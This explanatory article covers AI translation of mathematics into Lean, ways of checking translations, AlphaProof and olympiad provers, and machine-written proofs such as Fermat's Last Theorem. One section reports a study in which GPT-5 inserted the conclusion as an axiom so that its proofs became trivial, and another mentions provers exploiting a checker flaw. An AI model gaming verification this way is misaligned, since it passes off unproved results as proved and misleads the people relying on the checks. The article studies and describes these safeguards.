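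A formal statement is also easier to trust if it was written before the solution, because its writers could not have fitted it to the solution, even by accident. For example, Formal Conjectures already had a Lean statement of the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps, when someone announced a counterexample. A formal proof against that statement then confirmed the counterexample.

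## Experiments on AI translation of statements

Controlled experiments test how well AI systems translate written statements into formal ones, a task called autoformalization. They give the systems the same statements and count how many of the formal versions are faithful. Audits do not measure this ability cleanly, because people chose, edited and corrected many of the audited statements.

### What there is to measure

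The easiest measure is how many of a system's statements compile. This test catches misspelt names and mismatched types, but not a missing condition like the one left out of Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Comparing a translation with a reference translation symbol by symbol doesn't work either, because most theorems have several correct formal versions. For example, a textbook might state that the congruence ax ≡ b (mod n) has a solution whenever a is invertible modulo n. In Lean, the conclusion could be written as "n divides ax − b for some integer x", or as "ax = b for some x" using Mathlib's type of integers modulo n. Both are correct but share few symbols. A person or program therefore has to judge what a statement means, and no program can get this right in every case.

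### Ways of judging a translation

Researchers usually test other methods of checking translations against expert review, but experts disagree. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, asked three reviewers to grade 67 Lean translations from 0 to 10, where 9 or more meant faithful. One reviewer accepted 22 of them, while another accepted 8 of the 62 they graded. One of the original statements was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version looks the same, but Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition and the Lean statement is false. The reviewers graded this translation 10, 5 and 2.

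Reviewers can also agree on a wrong answer. Lean checks later showed that the majority had accepted at least three unfaithful translations in the study. One was false because it omitted the condition a ≤ b.

Careful experts also miss errors in their own translations. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 research papers into Lean by hand. The team, which includes Buzzard, reviewed every statement in depth and then had models from Anthropic and OpenAI look for mistranslations. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50. For seven other papers, they found that the published theorem itself lacked a condition, usually a trivial one.

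We found no controlled study of how well people spot wrong formal statements. Such a study would plant known errors among correct statements and count how many the reviewers caught. The Annals project comes close, but its count of errors the experts missed is only a minimum, because the AI audits may have missed some too.

Another method is to translate the formal statement back into prose and compare the result with the original. Builders of large datasets use this as a filter, and it lets people who can't read Lean help check translations. But an error in the formal statement can be missed in the prose. For example, a literal back-translation of Karazoupis's weakened Goldbach conjecture would keep the minus sign, and a reader would take it to mean ordinary subtraction. A translator that recognises the conjecture might also give the correct version instead of the weakened one. Zhang and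 colleagues mention the method but did not test it, so its error rate is unclear.

If a trusted formal version already exists, a program can try to prove in Lean that it and the new statement imply each other. Such a proof is solid evidence, but a failed attempt means little, because the program may have missed a proof that exists. When Zhang and colleagues compared 183 pairs of translations that their AI judges had accepted, the program proved 113 pairs equivalent and left 70 undecided.

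The proof search must also be limited because any two true theorems imply each other. One can prove either without using the other, so a strong enough prover could prove that Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to 17 + 18 = 35. Zhang and colleagues required each proof to use the statement it started from. *ProofBridge* (2025) describes a different limit, allowing only a fixed set of tactics to keep the proofs simple.

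The easiest way to check whether a translation preserves meaning is to show a language model the original statement and its formal version and ask for a grade. The grades depend on the model. *FormalScience* (2026) compares two AI judges on about 6,000 pairs of verdicts, which correlated only weakly (0.28 to 0.37), and the smaller model was consistently stricter. A panel of judges averages out such differences, but it can't correct mistakes that its members share. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the second judge changed very little.

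### Testing the judges

In *SHADOWBENCH*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test. For each theorem, they prepare a set of "shadows", smaller theorems that are together equivalent to the original. If the theorem is "A implies B and C", its shadows could be "A implies B" and "A implies C". A translation passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it. A translation that omits C fails the first condition, and one that claims more than the original fails the second.

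They compared this test and the older methods with expert verdicts on ShadowBench, which has 178 problems at postgraduate and research level, and ProofNet, which consists of undergraduate exercises. In the table, "correct" is the share of accepted translations that the experts also accepted, and "found" is the share of faithful translations that the method accepted.

| Method | ShadowBench: correct | ShadowBench: found | ProofNet: correct | ProofNet: found |
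|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling | 18% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Panel of three AI models | 24% | 9% | 87% | 89% |
| Proof of equivalence to a reference | 40% | 19% | 89% | 65% |
| Shadows | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

The older methods work tolerably on short exercises but badly on research-level mathematics. ShadowBench solutions contain several supporting definitions and lemmas on average, while ProofNet solutions contain none. The equivalence test checks only the final theorem, so it misses mistakes in the supporting parts.

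Shadows do much better, but they require someone to know the correct formal statement beforehand. Researchers can therefore use the method to grade AI systems on known theorems, but mathematicians can't use it to check whether the first formal version of a new theorem is right. The method also inherits any errors in the reference statement, which is why Han and colleagues withdrew one topology problem.

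They also used shadows to score AI systems that had to write both the statement and its proof. The best, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8 with added Lean tools, produced code that compiled for 61.8% of the problems, but only 11.2% passed the shadow test.

### Textbook statements

Zhang and colleagues tested the translation of statements without proofs. They took 227 statements from four open textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. These statements have no official Lean versions, so they counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded it at least 9 out of 10. In separate checks, human reviewers confirmed about 96% of the translations that this rule accepted, but only 77% to 81% of its rejections. Its errors are therefore mainly rejections of good translations.

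They tested eight systems, including their own agent, which ran on GPT-5.2 and could request a draft from a specialised translation model, search Mathlib and compile its attempts. Of the agent's translations, 87.2% compiled but only 57.7% also satisfied the judges. This gap of 29.5 percentage points was the largest among the eight systems. Gemini-2.5-Pro, working without tools, had the smallest gap, 1.3 points, but only because so few of its translations compiled. The judges accepted 27.3% of its translations, so a small gap does not indicate a good translator.

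The three reviewers graded all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but that the judges had rejected. By majority vote, they found 54 wrong and 13 faithful. The agent's true score was probably about 61%, allowing for those 13 and for the few wrong translations that the judges had accepted.

Compiler feedback accounts for most of the agent's gains and also for most of its wrong statements. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 45 accepted translations and 9 that compiled but were rejected by the judges. With Lean's error messages, it produced 127 accepted and 76 rejected. A model that edits until the errors stop can end up with a statement that compiles but means something different. Among runs with feedback, 83% of those that took one or two steps ended in an accepted translation, compared with 12% of those that took 19 or more, though harder statements also take more steps. Adding the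 search tools reduced the rejected translations from 76 to 57.

Newer models translate statements much better. In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same statements without tools. About 95% of their translations compiled. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted translations of 83% of the statements from each model, compared with 21% of its own under the same conditions. Two other AI models reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but that GPT-5.2 rejected. They classified four as translation errors and attributed the rest to GPT-5.2's misjudgements or to faults in the textbook statements. In nine cases, a Lean proof showed that a rejected translation was equivalent to one that GPT-5.2 had accepted from the other model.

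If translators improve and the judge does not, a larger share of the judge's rejections should be mistakes. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of good translations and 90% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, it rejects 270 bad and 70 good ones, so most of its rejections are correct. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 bad and 99 good ones, so most of its rejections are wrong.

The true success rate of the two newer models is therefore probably well above 83%. But nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, one of the reviewing models was Opus 5.5 itself, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

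Textbook statements are also easier to translate than research papers. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translated 20 papers, including the proofs, into Lean code that compiled without `sorry`. Four experts in optimisation then reviewed the results, two to each paper. They found no errors in 13 papers and 21 unfaithful statements in the other seven.

### When one model writes both the statement and the proof

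A model that must prove its own translation of a statement has an incentive to write one that is easy to prove. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether models do this on 303 logic problems, each of which gives some premises in English and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or, in many cases, uncertain. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to create Lean terms for the things mentioned, write the premises as axioms, and prove the conclusion or its negation. Because the models wrote the axioms, they could have added an unjustified one that made the proof trivial.

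There were four conditions:

- **Baseline.** The model chose its own answer and could report that it was uncertain.
- **Directed.** The model had to prove a given answer or report failure. It faced each problem twice, once for "true" and once for "false".
- **Nudged.** This was the same as directed, with a hint that a literal translation might not be enough and no worked example of reporting failure.
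- **Two-stage.** The model wrote the axioms and the theorem first. It then received them back with an instruction to add a proof and change nothing else.

In the first three conditions, 87% to 99% of the code compiled, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. Models mostly reported failure when they could not prove the required answer. In the baseline condition, 94% to 98% of their definite answers were right. An AI judge classified 124 wrong answers from these three conditions and found that 95 came from faithful translations. If that is correct, the error is in the problem or its answer key, because Lean had checked the proof. Nudging raised the share of unfaithful translations among the wrong answers from 16% to 35%, but these percentages are based on only 12 and 17 unfaithful translations.

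Results were worse in the two-stage condition, where GPT-5 added axioms during the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs, usually after an earlier attempt had failed. In most of these runs, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Added axioms are easy to detect by comparing the two stages, much as comparator checks a proof's axioms against a permitted list.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms at that stage, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises at the start. One problem gave the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asked whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as the conclusion, so the proof was trivial. Comparing the stages cannot catch this error because it was there from the beginning, and the AI judge missed it too. The judge also missed a translation in which "a design by Max" became a design that Max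 adores.

The two studies measure different things, so their results do not conflict. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model had nothing to gain by weakening a statement, and many translations were still wrong. Kim and colleagues looked for errors that make a proof possible, and found few when the model wrote everything in one pass. Together, the results suggest that most unfaithful statements are mistakes rather than deliberate, but a statement weakened by mistake is just as misleading. Logic puzzles with a few English premises are also weak evidence of how often a model would mistranslate research mathematics. Neither study trained a model with rewards for proving its own statements, which is where gaming would be most likely to develop.

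### Making faithful statements more likely

A program can find some errors by testing the statement itself. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs three tests on every statement. It looks for a counterexample, tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, and drops each hypothesis in turn to see whether the theorem still holds. An unnecessary hypothesis may be a sign that the statement does not mean what its writer intended.

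Of 1,527 statements that people had already labelled faithful or unfaithful, the first two tests flagged 47 as wrong, and 45 of those had been labelled unfaithful. The other two were versions of a textbook exercise that is false for n = 0 as written in Lean, so the tool was arguably right about them too. Adding the hypothesis test raised the number flagged to 85, of which 75 had been labelled unfaithful.

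But the tests found only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the others were true and consistent but differed in meaning from the written statement, which the tests can't detect because they don't use the written statement. The tests are worth running because they take little compute and are rarely wrong, but passing them is weak evidence of faithfulness.

If a problem has a definite answer, provers can also try several candidate answers. If a wrong answer can be proved, the formal statement must be unfaithful to the problem. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) reports that this method flagged 5.4% of machine-translated competition problems.

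Even a correct review can become outdated, because a later change to a definition changes every theorem that uses it. ProofPatch records each reviewer's decision along with the definitions behind the statement, and flags the statement for a new review if any of those definitions changes. Che and colleagues tested this on 229 real changes to Mathlib files, with 12,898 simulated reviews. The tool flagged 118 of the reviews, and comparing only the text of the statements would have missed 78 of those.

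Other methods improve the translator. Zhang and colleagues instructed their agent to check faithfulness before finishing, but the software didn't enforce this. *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) describes a stricter loop, in which the model must revise its statement until it passes both the compiler and a separate check against the written problem.

Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, based the training reward partly on whether the formal statement keeps the original meaning. In most earlier systems, the reward depended only on whether Lean accepted the output. Under the new reward, a complete proof of a wrong statement can earn as little as 0.3, while a complete proof of the right one earns at least 0.9. The share of problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct rose from 15.7% to 36.7%. Adding AIProver to Claude Code raised its score from 41.9% to 79.8%.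 The training also changed several other things, so the gains can't be attributed to the reward alone. A user with four attempts still has to work out which one is faithful.

Checking that translations are faithful can also help when people use Lean to find mistakes in written proofs. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a proof into small steps, translates the suspicious ones into Lean, and uses Lean's result only when an AI checker rates the translation as faithful. On 350 olympiad problems, the system correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.3% for GPT-5.4 reading the proofs directly.

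## AlphaProof and proof search at the mathematical olympiad

Google DeepMind trained its prover AlphaProof on millions of statements that a language model had translated into Lean, including mistranslated ones, which can still be useful for practice. In July 2024 AlphaProof and a geometry program together became the first AI system to reach silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils. DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025, and other teams have since built provers using the same general approach. The details are easiest to follow in *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), which presents a small prover built from scratch and released with all its code and data.

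### Practising against Lean

People have written far fewer Lean proofs than ordinary ones. Mathlib has about 255,000, which is few for AI training. A model can learn from the much larger body of ordinary written mathematics, but it may then produce plausible wrong steps. With reinforcement learning, the system generates its own examples. It tries to prove a statement, Lean checks the attempt, and successful proofs become training data. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, similarly learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. In Lean, the open goals correspond to the board position and a tactic to a move.

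AlphaProof needs many problems to train on, so DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate written problems into Lean. The diagram in Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) starts from around one million written problems, while Nature Asia's summary of the 2025 paper gives 80 million formal statements. If both figures describe the same collection, each problem had about 80 Lean versions on average.

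Many of these translations must have been unfaithful, but this mattered surprisingly little. If the translator turns Fermat's Last Theorem into Buzzard's false version, which allows zeros, AlphaProof can find a counterexample, because it tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. Lean accepts the disproof, so the system has learned something true about the formal statement, and the tactics it used will work elsewhere. If a translation is too weak, the system gets an easy exercise and learns less from it, but it still learns nothing false.

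A proof of a mistranslated problem doesn't solve the problem as written. DeepMind therefore had people translate the contest problems, but used a model to translate the training problems.

Bad translations still do some harm in training. Trivial statements waste computer time, and many contradictory hypotheses might teach a prover to look for contradictions instead of arguments. Harmonic, the company behind the prover Aristotle, trains in a similar way. Where its data included a written proof, it used an AI judge to remove formal proofs that did not match it, according to Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025).

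### How the search finds a proof

Given the remaining goals, the prover's neural network proposes tactics and estimates how far the proof still has to go. In NanoProof, a single network does both.

For example, the theorem `test` from the first section has the goal p ∧ q ∧ p. The network might propose `exact hp` and `apply And.intro`. Lean runs both immediately. The first fails because hp proves only p, and the search discards it. The second succeeds and leaves the goals p and q ∧ p. Neither depends on the other, so the search treats them as separate problems. `exact hp` proves p, another `apply And.intro` splits q ∧ p, and two more tactics finish the proof.

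The finished proof is a tree with five tactics, three of them on its longest branch. NanoProof's reward is minus the length of that branch, here −3. A one-step proof, `exact ⟨hp, hq, hp⟩`, would receive −1. Because only the longest branch counts, the reward favours proofs that divide into independent parts. The network's estimate of how far a proof has to go is a prediction of this reward.

Most tactics proposed for a hard problem don't lead to a proof, so the system has to choose which ones to pursue. AlphaProof does this with Monte Carlo tree search. Each round starts at the theorem and follows the most promising path to a position the search has not explored yet. There the network proposes tactics, Lean runs them, and the search uses the network's estimates for the new positions to update the estimates along the path.

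A goal needs only one tactic that works, so the search favors tactics with good estimates, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. When a tactic leaves several goals, all of them need proofs, so the search favors the hardest, which avoids wasting time on the easy ones if the hard one turns out to be impossible. *Reap* (2026) describes a prover modelled on AlphaProof that scores the difficulty of an unsolved goal as 1 − γⁿ⁻¹, where n is the estimated number of steps left and γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a goal two steps from the end scores 0.1 and one ten steps away scores about 0.61.

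A mistake does less harm in proof search than in chess, because a prover can return to any earlier proof state and use the network to generate more tactics. A chess program must commit to a move before its opponent replies.

When the search finds a proof, the system stores it and trains the network to propose the same tactics in the same positions and to estimate the remaining distance to a proof. It then uses the improved network to try more problems, which are picked by a part of the program called the matchmaker. The matchmaker mostly avoids problems the prover has solved several times in a row or has never solved, so practice stays near the limit of what the prover can do.

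All this depends on Lean's check being correct. Kripner and Straka found that the interface they used to run Lean had accepted some invalid proofs. They now export every proof their system finds and check it as a separate Lean file. The DeepSeek case showed that a prover can benefit from such a flaw without anyone noticing.

### Training on one problem

Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to a single very difficult problem because the system has no proof to learn from until it solves the problem, and searching longer with the same network may only repeat the same failures.

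DeepMind kept training AlphaProof during the contest. The system generated variations of the contest problem, such as special cases or versions with an extra assumption, and tried to prove or disprove them. It learned from the proofs and returned to the original problem, repeating this process until it had a full solution. Nobody had to check whether the variations were sensible, since only the original statement had to be faithful.

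Similarly, when Aristotle fails to solve a problem, Harmonic retrains it on the search records from its attempts at the problem and at the lemmas it proposed. The retrained model solved problems that the original model had failed to solve with the same amount of search.

### The 2024 result

The olympiad has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6, two in algebra and one in number theory. Only five contestants solved problem 6, the hardest of the year. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program that does not use Lean, solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Neither program solved problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics.

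Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, marked the solutions under the contest's rules. All four solutions got full marks, for a total of 28 points. A gold medal required at least 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. When DeepMind announced the result, Buzzard asked on Lean's discussion forum whether a system that spent three days on one problem could still earn a silver medal, since the students would have solved far more with that much time. His objection is fair, so the score is better read as a measure of which problems the systems could solve at all.

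People translated the problems by hand. DeepMind's announcement does not name the translators, but it thanks nine Lean experts for advice and contributions. Lean experts also added the explanatory comments in the published proofs, according to Eric Wieser, who worked on AlphaProof (Wieser 2024, *IMO results from Google DeepMind*).

The three problems AlphaProof solved asked for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive whole number n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n, where the brackets mean rounding down. The answer is the even integers. Including the answer in the Lean statement would have made the problem easier than the one the contestants faced, so the statement had the form "the set of all such α equals _", with the right-hand side blank. Wieser confirmed this in the thread and added that the team had blocked any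 entry that would change the type of the equation. Buzzard said that otherwise he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds".

According to the *Nature* paper, as a reader quotes it in Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could also run Python programs, generate hundreds of candidate answers for problems 1, 2, 5 and 6. It found the right answer to all four. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the candidates. A wrong guess could only waste computer time, because a false candidate has no proof if the formal statement is faithful. A right answer still needed a proof, and AlphaProof never found one for problem 5.

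The solver could also fill the blank with the question itself, as in comparator's Riemann hypothesis example. A person therefore has to confirm that the blank contains a real answer, though for "the even integers" that takes only a moment.

Lean's check was especially valuable here because the proofs were odd. Floris van Doorn noticed that the solution to problem 2 starts with an induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2, with the whole argument in the base case and a trivial induction step. Kim Morrison, a mathematician who works on Lean, thought the style looked more like AlphaZero playing against Lean than like Gemini imitating human proofs. A marker could spend hours on such a proof and might suspect an error. But such a proof gives little help to a reader who wants to know why the theorem is true.

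### Lean provers and human judges

At the 2025 olympiad, some of the leading systems produced formal proofs, while others wrote ordinary solutions for people to judge. The table also includes the Putnam competition, a twelve-problem contest for university students in North America.

| Contest | System | Result | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 4 of 6 problems | Lean and a geometry program; two mathematicians awarded the points |
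| Olympiad 2025 | Aristotle | 5 of 6 problems | Lean and a geometry program |
| Olympiad 2025 | Seed-Prover (ByteDance) | Silver or gold, depending on the account | Lean and a geometry program |
| Olympiad 2025 | OpenAI's model; DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 of 42 points each | Human judges |
| Putnam 2025 | AxiomProver | 12 of 12 problems, 8 in exam time | Lean |
| Olympiad 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (RedNote) | 42 of 42 points | Not clear |

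Harmonic credits Seed-Prover with a gold-medal score, while the Lean FRO's history of Lean lists a silver. The difference may come from whether they count proofs found after the contest ended.

For each problem, Aristotle's language model writes an informal proof, breaks it into short lemmas and translates their statements into Lean. A tree search like AlphaProof's then tries to prove the lemmas and the theorem. If it doesn't find a proof of the theorem, the model revises the list of lemmas, keeping those that Lean has accepted. Harmonic's staff translated the contest problems by hand, and the system did everything else, including translating the lemmas. A mistranslated lemma does no lasting damage, since a false lemma can't be proved and a true but irrelevant one doesn't help to prove the theorem.

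Harmonic gives an example of an error that the formal check caught in a draft solution to problem 4, which is about sequences of whole numbers. The model used "decreasing" for sequences that always fall, sequences that never rise, and sequences that fall at some point, and confused the three. Formalizing the argument exposed the gaps, and Aristotle filled them while keeping the main idea. A human judge might also have caught the error, but only by reading closely.

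Formal checking did not bring a higher score in 2025. Harmonic's Aristotle, which used it, solved five problems, and OpenAI and DeepMind also scored 35 points, the value of five full solutions. DeepMind had done well with AlphaProof and Lean the year before, but this time its system wrote proofs in ordinary prose. Harmonic argues that checking a complicated written proof can be almost as hard for a person as creating it. That seems exaggerated for olympiad problems, since human markers grade hundreds of solutions every year. It is more persuasive for research, where there may be only a handful of qualified readers.

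Formal results are also hard to compare if every company writes its own version of the problems. All five non-geometry problems of 2025 asked contestants to find an answer, and a company could make any of the five statements slightly easier when formalizing it. Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, published Lean versions of the problems and wrote that companies that did not agree on a common version would have "earned criticism for evading comparability".

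Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that an AI model achieved a perfect score for the first time at the 2026 olympiad. The Chinese company RedNote announced the result, and Chen mentions neither a formal proof nor who graded the solutions. The Lean FRO's history records the Lean medals of 2024 and 2025 but no olympiad result for 2026. Work on formal provers had largely shifted to other problems by then.

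### Isabelle

In *Lean*, a talk at an AI conference in May, de Moura (2026) observed that every medal-level olympiad system with formal proofs used Lean. He created Lean, but the record supports him. The method could also use Isabelle, whose kernel could check the same proofs, and some earlier research did. Kripner and Straka credit Baldur, which worked in Isabelle, with pioneering the use of a language model to write a whole proof at once. Draft, Sketch, and Prove, an early version of Aristotle's method of turning a written argument into lemmas, also used Isabelle. The benchmark miniF2F began with parallel versions in Lean, Isabelle, HOL Light and Metamath. But no Isabelle system has matched the olympiad results of the Lean provers.

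### What a formal proof costs

Axiom, the company that makes AxiomProver, received the Putnam problems from an official proctor as each half of the exam began on 6 December 2025. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) compares AxiomProver's proofs with those of the company's own mathematicians.

For problem A5, about arrangements of numbers that rise and fall in a given pattern, the mathematicians and AxiomProver found the same idea, which can be explained in a couple of paragraphs. AxiomProver's Lean proof has 2,054 lines and took 518 minutes to generate, longer than the six-hour exam. For problem B4, one of the mathematicians had a proof that fits in a single picture, while AxiomProver went through the cases in 1,061 lines. Its 652-line proof of problem A1 took 110 minutes and 7 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), according to Axiom Math's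 *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*.

In return, Axiom could rely on proofs that its staff had not yet understood. The mathematicians found the solution to B1, a geometry problem, hard to follow until they drew the configuration themselves. Almost everyone in the office had failed to solve A6, which AxiomProver solved in five hours with a clumsy calculation that, in Axiom's view, no person would write. If the solutions had been in prose, somebody would have had to work through them before the company could announce 12 out of 12.

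Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) explains that AxiomProver can translate a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then prove it. Someone therefore still has to read the Lean statement to check that it matches the original problem, which is easy enough for most Putnam problems. Zhao (2026), in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, notes that Axiom reports checking the proofs with SafeVerify, a tool for verifying Lean submissions.

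According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent soon matched AxiomProver by solving all twelve problems, and Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven.

### DeepMind's successor

AlphaProof Nexus, which DeepMind announced in May 2026, applies formal proof search to open problems. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) ran it on 353 open Erdős problems in Lean. It resolved nine at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, though Adamczewski and Bloom later reduced that count to seven. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about whole-number sequences.

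Like AlphaProof, the system has to fill in a blank, but the blank is more clearly marked. *h1* (2026) describes a Lean file that marks which parts the agent may change. Some hold the proof, and others hold a value inside the statement, such as whether the conjecture is true or false. The agent must leave everything else unchanged, so it cannot weaken the statement to make the proof easier, and a reader knows where to look for its answer.

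Tsoukalas and colleagues also built a much simpler agent, in which a language model writes a proof, Lean checks it, and the model tries again. It solved the same Erdős problems, but cost more on the hardest ones. Seed-Prover had already reached olympiad level by writing whole proofs and revising them until Lean accepted them, rather than building them one tactic at a time. Elaborate search therefore seems to save money more than it extends what a strong model can do, and Lean's checking, which all these systems use, seems to matter more than elaborate search. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether tree search with small models can compete with large general models given equal computing power. Their own system solved 50.8% of the miniF2F test problems in up to 16 attempts each, with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing.

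*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a test in which Aristotle had to formalize the main results of two research papers on Erdős problems. After 40 hours on one paper, it delivered 751 lines with two `sorry`s in place of proofs of the paper's two deepest steps, which its report described as beyond what it could automate. For the other paper, it produced 24 lines containing one theorem with `sorry` as its proof. LeanMarathon's own system finished both, with 8,513 lines for one and 3,988 for the other.

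## Large machine-written proofs released by AI laboratories

AxiomProver's Putnam proofs run to hundreds or a few thousand lines of Lean. Since June 2026, AI laboratories have released proofs of one million to 43 million lines. Nobody will read one of these in full, so confidence in them has to come from computer checks and from reading the theorem statement, which can itself be very long.

### What people had managed

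Formal proofs of major theorems used to take years. The one for the Kepler conjecture took about 20 person-years. In 2012 Georges Gonthier's team finished a Rocq proof of the odd order theorem, which says that every finite group with an odd number of elements breaks down into commutative pieces. The work took 15 people six years, according to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (Han Yangmei 韩扬眉, 2026).

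Lean's best-known project of this kind, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, began when Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked Lean users to check a complicated new proof of his. According to the Simons Foundation, *Nature* reported the first confirmed results in 2021. The volunteers finished in July 2022, about a year and a half after they started.

Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, describe a different kind of collaboration, with 34 authors. They took 4,694 short equations such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, where ◇ is any way of combining two objects into a third. For every pair, they asked whether the first equation implies the second, 22,028,942 questions in all. No moderator could have reviewed that many answers, so contributors had to submit them in Lean. The project ran from September 2024 to April 2025. Automated methods settled almost everything, but the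 hardest question took several months and more than 4,000 lines.

Rocq also has formal proofs of the four-colour theorem and of the fifth Busy Beaver number, the most steps a five-state Turing machine can take before it halts (47,176,870). The Kepler team did part of its work in Isabelle. But the 2026 releases by Anthropic, Axiom and OpenAI are all in Lean.

Machine-written proofs lack a safeguard that the human-led projects had. In those projects, the people who wrote the definitions also worked with them for months or years, which is a good way to notice a mistake.

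### Proving a theorem without its assumptions

Buzzard's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) describes how quickly the scale changed. In May 2026 a paper written by ChatGPT gave a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős. The argument used a deep theorem of number theory whose proof takes more than 100 pages. Within days, the company Logical Intelligence formalised the paper. Buzzard and his colleague Thomas Browning looked at the code and found that it proved only that the counterexample holds if the deep theorem does.

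A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version that assumed nothing beyond the standard axioms. OpenAI's model Sol had written 1.2 million lines in three weeks, including the missing number theory. By comparison, Mathlib had taken nine years to reach 2.3 million lines.

Lean would accept both versions, but they prove different things. A reader can tell them apart from the formal statement, because the first version has the deep theorem as a hypothesis.

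### Fermat's Last Theorem

Between 7 and 17 August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. They wrote about 13 million lines, more than five times the length of Mathlib. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* stresses that the novelty is the checking, since the agents followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and occasionally suggested what to do next.

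The agents shared their work through Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. It keeps every theorem on a separate card. A proof on one card may cite the statement on another before anyone has proved it, so many agents can work at once. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, from Anthropic, explains that because the platform checks each card separately, two cards could in principle rely on each other and both pass. When the last card passed, a Claude agent told the team that the honest wording was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

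The team then recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform and built them as a single Lean project. That build fails if the final theorem depends on a `sorry` or on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. Comparator accepted the result against a reference file that imports only Mathlib. Nanoda, patched for speed, also accepted the proof. The build also derives Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the team's statement, so readers have no new definitions to examine.

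The intermediate statements only had to be true and strong enough for the next step, not faithful to anything in the literature. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before work on it began, which caught several false ones. On the last day, a reviewing agent passed a false lemma because it had argued that one case held instead of computing it. Another agent then computed the case and found a counterexample. As with Aristotle's lemmas, a mistake like this only wastes time.

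The names of the intermediate theorems can still mislead. The proof contains a "Ribet" theorem and a "Mazur" theorem, but only in the restricted form this argument needs, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general results. The documentation also says that the code "has not been refereed as mathematics".

Buzzard had good reason to refuse to vouch for the proof until he had compiled it, even though the theorem's statement is short. Anthropic had run all the checks described above itself, and a company's report that its code compiles is not independent confirmation. After the build succeeded on the borrowed 96-core machine, Buzzard said that the code "proves Fermat's Last Theorem with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

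Few people could repeat this at home, because a clean build takes almost six hours on a machine of that size. Anthropic gave Buzzard access to one, so a determined sceptic would want to run the build on a computer that the company does not control. The code is public, so anyone who can pay for such a machine can do this.

The proof is also a poor basis for further work. In Claude's own assessment, about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Moving the project from Lean 4.30 to Lean 4.33 changed 7,620 proof files, and 5,672 of them needed individual repair. Buzzard's own Fermat project at Imperial College London, which has funding until 2029, aims instead to build a library that people can read and reuse. The proof did fill the last gap in *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, a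 long-running list of well-known results, which now gives the share with a formal proof as 100%.

### The classification of finite simple groups

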